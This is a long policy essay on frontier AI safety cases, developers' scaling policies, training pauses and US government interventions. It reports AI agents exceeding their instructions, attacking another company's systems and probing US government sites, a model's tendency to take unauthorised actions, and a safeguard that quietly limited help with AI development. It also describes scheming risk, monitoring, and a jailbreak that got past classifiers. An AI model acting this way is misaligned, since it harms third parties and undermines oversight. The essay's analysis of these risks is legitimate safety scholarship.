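The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro launched in late March 2025 without the safety report that critics said Google had promised. The scheming paper followed in May. The reviewers consulted a model card dated June, which cited the paper and stated that the March version had not reached an alert threshold. This suggests the case played some part in the decision to deploy.

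Other documents suggest the opposite. The paper covered use inside the company, but the March launch was public. In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its approach to misalignment "exploratory" and set no explicit risk acceptance criteria for it. If that was already true in March, no score on the sixteen tests would automatically have stopped the release.

The gaps that the reviewers found are unsurprising for a research paper, but they would be much more serious in a document that justified releasing a model. Readers should be able to tell which kind of document this is, and DeepMind could tell them in a sentence.

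### What safety engineers want

Feakins and colleagues think much of the trouble comes from starting the safety case too late. In established industries, engineers begin it during design and maintain it until they retire the system. Writers on frontier AI mostly start with the finished model, after the developer has made choices that affect the risk, such as whether to leave material about weapons out of the training data.

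Safety engineers also routinely keep a log of hazards, record what they did about each one, and name somebody who accepts the remaining risk. Frontier safety cases often omit these steps. One published template goes directly from test results to the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why those results would establish it. The DeepMind reviewers found the same fault in the scheming case.

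Advocates of frontier safety cases often point to their use in nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues conclude that if developers drop the methods those industries use, they cannot claim the same record in support of their own documents.

The objection that frontier AI is too new for the old methods is partly right. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) agrees that emerging practice often departs from established risk management, but points out that most AI risk standards predate frontier models and deal with narrower systems. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods would be hard to apply to frontier AI. Their example of a better case covers training, release and later monitoring, but its evidence comes from existing frontier research. Better structure would make gaps in the evidence easier to see,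 but someone would still have to fill them.

Two of the DeepMind reviewers raised a different worry in August 2026. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but is weaker evidence now that companies are in a hurry and AI can write a coherent document without anyone understanding the system.

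One proposal would require the person who approves a release to make a separate case that their own understanding is good enough. They would have to explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what the system will do, challenge the argument, and revise it when something changes. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. An executive who could not say which test result would change the decision would presumably not meet this requirement.

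The team tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants to use a frontier model to write code for robots working near people. They found that it improved the safety argument and the design, as well as the paperwork. But they have not yet tested any real decision-maker, and an executive under pressure to release could probably learn the answers.

### Greenblatt's argument

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that companies will produce convincing cases in time. In early 2025, he estimated that if a company built AI within four years that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, the chance that the leading companies could make a "high-assurance" case for such systems would be under 20%. Such a case would have to show that the total risk of existential catastrophe from a company's AI, over the company's lifetime,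 is below about 0.25%.

Greenblatt's first reason is security. Anyone who steals the model can remove its safeguards, so the company would have to protect it against the most determined efforts of the most capable governments. He thinks no company is likely to manage this in four years.

His second reason is that the model might be scheming. Even if the evidence turned out unusually favorable, which he thought about 15% likely, he would still put the chance of scheming at 3%. The company would need another argument to cut the risk to 0.25%. He thought monitoring and restricting the model might achieve part of that reduction, but probably with major drawbacks.

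Earlier AI systems could help with the research. Greenblatt imagined them tripling the pace of safety work for one year and multiplying it by ten for another. After halving the total for delays and other difficulties, he got about six extra years of research. But most of that would come from the more powerful systems, and the company would first need a case that they were not sabotaging the research.

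He also expects companies to go ahead without a case. A pause long enough to produce one could last years and ruin a company's competitive position. He doesn't think a relatively responsible company should pause alone, because it could use its models to reduce the risk from less careful rivals.

The 0.25% limit is not unreasonably strict. Spread over ten years, it is a risk of 1 in 4,000 per year, slightly above HSE's proposed ceiling for major industrial accidents. Greenblatt concedes that a safety case with a 5% limit would be easier to make, but few people would call a 5% risk safe.

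The scheming figures are more open to dispute because they depend on how likely someone thinks scheming is before seeing any evidence. A person who starts with odds ten times lower than Greenblatt's would reach about 0.3% on the same favourable evidence, close to his limit. Littlewood and Strigini found that conclusions drawn from clean records also depend on prior belief. Even so, a regulator who starts with Greenblatt's belief would have good reason to reject a safety case that rests on a more optimistic one.

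His advice against pausing is the weakest part. As he admits, the leaders of less responsible companies will reason the same way, and each company can believe its rivals are worse. His advice also assumes governments will not make everyone wait.

Greenblatt also complains that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that he is really criticising safety cases done as a paper exercise, which they dislike too. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't address his prediction that companies will lack the evidence.

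Nobody can test Greenblatt's prediction yet because the AI he had in mind has not been built, but events since then mostly fit it. Anthropic has dropped a promise to write an "affirmative case" for its more dangerous models. Greenblatt thought a high-assurance case would need security level 5, the top of a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. It may accept less if its security at least matches what other companies apply to similar models, which reflects the competitive pressure Greenblatt described.

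By contrast, Google DeepMind now promises a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. Greenblatt had complained that its earlier framework committed it to no precautions at all. Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk are closer to what he recommended. He thought that when a company would go ahead anyway, estimating the risk was often more useful than trying to prove safety.

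### Who could have refused?

No public record shows that a body with the power to refuse has accepted a safety case for a frontier model. Under Google DeepMind's framework, "the appropriate governance function" within Google makes this decision. It considers a safety case only when a model has reached a critical level. Below that level, Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable.

The April 2026 version of the framework adds a lower level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. The company must then periodically assess the remaining risk but need not write a safety case. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, calls the definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level.

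Outsiders have reviewed some of these arguments, but they had no power to block deployment. The six reviewers found important gaps in the scheming case a year after DeepMind published it. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report in October 2025 and a later report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, in both cases when the model was already in use.

A business that buys access to a frontier model could refuse to use it without a safety case. The imaginary robotics company would need one for the model in order to argue that its own robots were safe. But Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not currently give their customers safety cases.

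## What have developers done without a safety case?

Frontier developers have released their models under safety rules they wrote themselves. The rules list dangerous abilities, commit the company to test for them, and describe the protections a model needs once it has one of those abilities. Anthropic published the first set in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had published their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

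A company that writes its own rules can change them, and it also judges whether it has kept them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of changes to its policy. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. Its reason, that rushing makes tests worse, was fair, but a nuclear operator would have had to persuade its regulator to accept the change.

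### Claude Opus 4

Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were increasingly strict sets of protections. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the next set in place.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 protections. The company had not established that the model could seriously help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out.

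Anthropic counted the uncertainty against the model, as a licensing regulator would. But a regulator would have kept the model out of use, whereas Anthropic deployed it with added safeguards, so whether its approach was good enough depends on those safeguards.

Anthropic's 2024 plan for preventing misuse had four layers. The company would vet customers who needed looser restrictions, such as safety testers. Classifiers would read prompts and answers as they appeared and block the dangerous ones. In slower monitoring afterwards, a cheap model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a better model. Staff would also look for new jailbreaks, partly by paying outsiders to report them, and retrain the classifiers. Much of this relies on AI models reading text, so a request disguised well enough to fool one layer might fool another.

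In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 of the policy, dated 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. The company called this a minor revision. It made the security claim easier to support, as a speed limit does for the shuttle, but unlike a speed limit, it did not reduce the risk of theft by the insiders it excluded.

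### The promise to pause

Anthropic described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if those measures were not ready.

A footnote in Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its own restrictions, at first only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund report that the policy's second version let it do so if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

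In the policy, Anthropic also came close to promising a safety case. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would write an "affirmative case". This document would identify the most pressing risks from a model that pursued goals its developer did not intend, and explain how Anthropic had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had promised not to rely on that judgement alone, so it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Two weeks later, it dropped the commitment to write an affirmative case.

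A policy rewrite of this size takes longer than two weeks, so the timing is no evidence that Opus 4.6 prompted it. But the episode does illustrate a weakness that Anthropic saw in the old policy. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would commit it to expensive protections or even a pause.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it moves the most demanding items into the second group.

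| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready | Implied pause in training and release | No commitment to pause |
| Threshold for automated AI research | Does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Compresses two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Argument owed at that threshold | Affirmative case | "Strong argument", as a recommendation to the industry |
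| Security against theft by governments | Commitment for a later safety level | Recommendation to the industry |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections, whatever competitors do |

In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all released models, plus internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and must estimate the risk and explain why the company decided to go ahead. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it says are not "hard commitments". If a competitor has a more effective protection at comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it.

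A Risk Report is not a safety case, because Anthropic can conclude in it that the risk is too high and release the model anyway. Publishing the report is closer to accepting the risk openly. If the estimates are candid, the report is more useful to outsiders than a weak argument that the model is safe.

### The argument from competition

Anthropic defended the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and everyone ends up worse off. It argued that the danger to the public depends on what all frontier developers do. If Anthropic stopped to build better protections and the others did not, the public would face much the same danger from the others. Less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

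The first part of this argument concerns marginal risk, which Google DeepMind's framework also takes into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each have a dangerous model and inadequate safeguards. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if neither releases its model, 2% if one does, and 2.5% if both do. If both release, each company can truthfully say that, given its rival's release, its own adds only half a percentage point. But together they have added 2.4 points, so 1.4 points are missing from the two companies' accounts.

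Version 3.0 partly addresses this. Risk Reports must assess overall risk as well as marginal risk, so in the example each company would have to publish the 2.5%. If Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. This identifies who is responsible for the decision, which the FAA never did for SpaceShipTwo's feather, although both bodies are Anthropic's own.

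The claim about safety research is harder to assess. The claim is, in effect, that a pause by Anthropic would leave the world in more danger, because the good Anthropic does at the frontier outweighs the pressure it puts on everyone else to hurry. That may be true, but Anthropic is a poor judge of it because it has a large commercial interest in the answer.

### Objections and replies

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, going ahead without adequate protections would have damaged the company's reputation and might have led a government to step in. A pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and could have pushed others to act. If Anthropic instead publishes a report in which it calls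 the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release, this will not have the same effect.

They were less troubled by this than some critics, because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They set out three options for a company in its position. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks.

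Other people felt misled. Many had understood the pause as binding, and some had planned around it. Defenders of the change replied that people should have expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal, and that the policy had always included the escape clause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause. The critics have the stronger argument, because a condition in a footnote is a poor way to tell the public that a safety promise depends on competitors. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic did not correct the impression it had given.

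If companies cannot be careful alone, the obvious remedy is a law that binds all of them. Karnofsky wrote that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund replied that, by its own logic, Anthropic should then be campaigning harder for it. They also thought the company could have made more promises that required little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain capability.

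Other industries also have an incentive not to declare a threshold, but they haven't abolished thresholds. A reactor operator, for example, loses money when a measurement comes out badly. The inspectors at Sizewell B kept the limit and had people independent of the supplier search the program for faults. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations exist to do this for frontier models. As Williams and Freund pointed out, that was a reason to help create some. It does less to explain why the company needed to relax its standard.

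Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and gives it a say in who does the review. Under version 3.0, an outside review was required only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic had cut a lot from the published report. Version 3.3, from May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Neither change gives an outsider the power to stop a release.

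### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners working on cyber defence, a restriction it said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, an ability as useful to criminals as to people fixing them. Anthropic had earlier held a 24-hour review before letting its own staff use the model widely.

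That was correct, but version 3.0 of the policy had removed its references to cyber operations two months earlier. The old version had not made them a formal category either, but it had listed them as something Anthropic was actively assessing. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal and guessed that the company had come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to be catastrophic.

Version 3.1 of the policy, which took effect on 2 April, states that Anthropic remains free to pause or take other measures that the policy does not require. Anthropic used that freedom when it restricted access to Mythos. The decision seems sensible, since it gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. But it depended on the judgement of the people in charge that month, and the policy would also have allowed them to release the model to everyone.

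The 24-hour review was well timed, because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it, but a day is short. Suppose reviewers examined 3,000 independent sessions and found nothing seriously wrong. They could be 95% confident that the model seriously misbehaves in fewer than one session in 1,000. If employees then ran 50,000 sessions a day (both figures are invented), there could still be up to 50 bad sessions daily. A review like this can catch little besides frequent misbehavior.

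### OpenAI stops training

Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders accept or reject, and a board committee oversees those leaders. The leaders have plenty of discretion in judging whether a risk has been "sufficiently minimized".

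In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly went beyond their instructions, and in one case attacked another company's systems from a test environment. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic had applied the same reasoning to Claude Opus 4, but OpenAI applied it at an earlier stage,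 while the model was still in development.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pause applied to the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to collect evidence about the model's behaviour.

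OpenAI had previously monitored its internal coding agents and its riskiest training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. It extended the monitoring and added a rule for when to pause work. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

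That is a real stop rule, because it sets a time limit and makes stopping the default. California had no such rule when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The plan to learn from smaller training runs is less reassuring, because a larger run may produce abilities that no smaller one did, and the smaller runs would then provide little evidence about them.

On 25 September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, adds that the pause also covered evaluation and any tool use by the models, but left ChatGPT and other public services running. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the latest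 problem had occurred.

In that case, an alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached a human team three minutes later, so the new monitoring apparently worked. But the barriers that should have prevented what triggered the alarm failed, even after a summer of work to strengthen them.

Anthropic made a smaller cutback after finding three incidents of its own in a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused nonessential training.

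Three days after the second pause, OpenAI delayed the release of a finished version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's tendency to take unauthorised actions.

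OpenAI stopped twice in three months and stayed in business, which is some evidence against the claim that a company cannot afford to stop alone. But the first pause in training lasted two weeks. Greenblatt's argument, like Anthropic's, was about a pause long enough to produce convincing evidence, which might take years. OpenAI also had little choice by September, since US government agencies were among those affected.

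### Safety cases for training

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that it will be hard to make a safety case for an AI model as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

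*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary of the guidelines by 卜, describes the procedure. The training team argues that it has dealt with how it trains the model to behave, confines it, and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist, and a head or vice-president of research, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

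Several other rules apply once training has started:

- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically.
- The company keeps records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- Staff have a plan ready to halt every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety argument.
- After a serious incident, the company publishes its findings and tells affected outsiders as soon as possible.

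OpenAI's plan addresses several complaints about earlier frontier safety cases. Feakins and colleagues objected that developers start the case after finishing the model, whereas OpenAI would start its case before training continues. The dissenting report resembles outside reviewers' counter-arguments to DeepMind's scheming case, but it would arrive before the decision rather than a year later. The plan to halt affected runs also allows for a safety case going out of date.

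The guidelines, at least as OpenAI and the Chinese summary describe them, don't set a risk acceptance criterion, so two reviewers could apply quite different standards to the same argument. OpenAI was still putting the practices into effect when it published them. Everyone with a veto works for the company. The guidelines would hold senior leaders responsible for the safety case in their performance reviews, which should help, but those leaders also have release dates to meet.

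The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes a case of that conflict. It reports that two employees warned top executives months before the summer's incidents, and that the executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. A veto would have given the employees' concerns more force only if one of the senior reviewers had been willing to use it.

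It is therefore important that people outside the training team can see the documents. Under the guidelines, the safety case is open to internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, and auditors get enough access to check it. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.

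In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. The researchers deny acting outside the company's norms. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged the company to keep its promise about outside auditors and not to use their dismissal to justify limiting that work. They also warned that colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns. The letter gives one side of a dispute. Still, the fear it describes would weaken the dissenting report in particular, because that report depends on an employee being willing to tell senior colleagues that they are wrong.

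The Preparedness Framework is changing as well. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the entire framework. OpenAI itself said only that it needed a broader approach that would build on the framework and extend it across training and release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlined such an approach, which involves confining models during research, monitoring them closely when staff use them, and protecting against misuse after release.

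### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the model's weights. Moonshot could not recall the weights after publishing them, so the protection had to be in the model itself.

Keeping examples of attacks out of a model's training data has limited effect, because a model that learns to program well will also learn a good deal about breaking into programs.

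Leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data suits open-weight models better than most safeguards do. A model can't easily repeat what it never learned, even when it runs on servers where Moonshot has no classifier. However, anyone with the weights can train the model further, and the missing material is not hard to find. Moonshot deserves credit for the precaution, but it does not show that the model is safe.

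### A proposal to wait together

By the end of November, OpenAI was also arguing from competition. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. It proposed that all frontier developers agree on a series of capability thresholds. At each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before building anything more capable. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model.

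Anthropic had used much the same reasoning in February to turn its strictest promises into recommendations. OpenAI's proposal would turn such recommendations back into obligations if everyone accepted them. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, because companies could compare their scores. But it doesn't specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass. Someone would also need to judge whether a developer has passed. If each company judges itself, it will have an incentive to overlook problems, as Anthropic found with its own old policy.

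## What have governments done about frontier models that lack safety cases?

A government could judge whether a developer has passed a safety threshold, since it doesn't compete with developers. In June 2026, the US government made such a judgement about Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model three days after its launch. The government had published no standard for such decisions and did not explain in its letter to the company what was wrong.

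### Fable 5's safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went to the small group of cyber defenders who already had Claude Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic had to prevent the public from using the abilities that had led it to restrict Mythos Preview.

It relied mainly on classifiers that checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training a competitor on its answers. When a classifier found one, the service passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. This is a limit on use, like the shuttle's daylight rule. Anthropic doesn't have to show that Fable 5 answers questions about viruses safely if it never answers them. But Anthropic does have to show that the classifiers recognise such questions,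 and the classifiers are also learned components.

Anthropic allowed for its classifiers' mistakes by making them block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. A disguised request that gets slightly past the boundary should then reach only harmless material. In biology, this margin covered almost the whole subject, including ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. In August, a retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

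At launch, the classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. To illustrate with invented numbers, if they interrupted 4% of sessions and one session in 100,000 was a serious attempt to cause harm, then 3,999 of every 4,000 interrupted sessions would be harmless, even if the classifiers caught every attempt. Most users could tolerate the interruptions because they still got an answer from a good model, but professional biologists lost much of their reason to use Fable 5.

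Anthropic had evidence that the safeguards were strong. Outsiders seeking rewards spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and found none, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic disclosed this and wrote that it probably could not prevent all such jailbreaks. It aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could catch attackers before they did much damage. That claim is more believable than one of perfect resistance, but AISI's result left it in some doubt, and nobody outside the company had to accept it before the launch.

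Another safeguard in Fable 5 limited the model's help with developing frontier AI models without notifying users when it applied. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after complaints and promised to make the limits visible.

### The shutdown

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. After the US government learned of their report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

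Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models worldwide. Export control was an odd way to address a jailbreak, which works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have obeyed the order and still left the jailbreak available to every American user.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair, a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through, and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts. Anthropic says the few responses that get through are too vague to help an attacker. It also monitors for misuse and keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days so it can investigate. However, the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary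 coding and debugging.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, after almost three weeks offline. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did hold that view of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the repair required a worldwide shutdown.

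### An impossible standard?

On the night of the order, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying the same standard for recalls to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It said the government had acted because of a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, and that every safeguard in the industry has such jailbreaks.

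The company also argued, on grounds of marginal risk, that withdrawing Fable 5 didn't stop attackers because they could get the same help from other models. It had asked eight other models to demonstrate the exploit, including some much weaker ones and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, and all eight succeeded.

The first argument is valid if the government's standard was "no narrow jailbreaks". Nobody outside the government can tell whether it was, because the letter cited national security without giving details, and Anthropic says officials described their evidence only verbally. Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, the company it acted against.

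Officials may have worried that a gap in Fable 5's classifiers could be a warning of worse gaps, since those classifiers guard a model with far more dangerous abilities than the eight others. Anthropic's comparison shows how little harm this jailbreak could do, but not how likely a more serious one was. The government did not go on to apply an impossible standard. It let Fable 5 return although Anthropic still expected people to find jailbreaks, and OpenAI released a powerful new model in July.

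Anthropic's complaint about the process is stronger. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair procedure "grounded in technical facts". When California suspended Cruise, the DMV gave its reasons in a written order, so Cruise and the public knew what the dispute was about. Anthropic had to work out what to fix from a demonstration and a third party's report.

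The best defence of the government is that it had to act quickly. If the jailbreak had been universal, attackers could have used it all weekend while lawyers prepared for a hearing. That may justify issuing an order on a Friday evening without a full explanation, but the government should still have provided one the following week.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. The scale could help a government decide when to step in, but it can't show that a model is safe enough to release, because it rates jailbreaks only after somebody has found them.

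### GPT-5.6 and its twenty customers

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, having just seen Fable 5 go offline after its release.

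The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only that the company had told the government who the participants were, but Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that customers needed government clearance first. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) adds that officials decided case by case, using unclear criteria. The reported aim was to give US intelligence agencies time to spot threats before criminals and hostile governments got access.

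OpenAI had some evidence that the model fell short of the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete attack by itself. OpenAI had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, though the amount of searching doesn't show how many jailbreaks are left.

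As a staged release, the preview was well suited to showing whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work, which OpenAI said it wanted to learn. It could provide little evidence about misuse, since the twenty companies got access because they were trusted not to misuse the model. Axios reported that the government supported a wider release unless further testing raised concerns, but OpenAI did not specify in its announcement what would count as a concern.

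GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had cooperated with the arrangement but did not want it to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

### Voluntary tests, secret standards

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump signed an executive order meant to deal with models like these. The order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and they choose those partners together.

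All of this is voluntary and concerns only cyberattacks. The order sets no consequence for a bad result, and its section on frontier models states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance. On paper, a developer that cannot show its model is safe may still release it.

The Fable 5 shutdown ten days later suggested otherwise. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions together amount to a de facto licensing system. That seems about right for June 2026, when a developer couldn't be sure of keeping a powerful model on the market without the government's approval and had no published rules for getting it.

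The framework that followed did not help much. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials reviewed a draft with the leading companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements with the companies afterwards.

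There is a decent argument for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and hackers might learn from them. This argument doesn't apply to the pass mark or to the rules on what happens to a model that fails.

Making the tests compulsory would not be enough either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal to make CAISI test every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so the institute pointed out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing.

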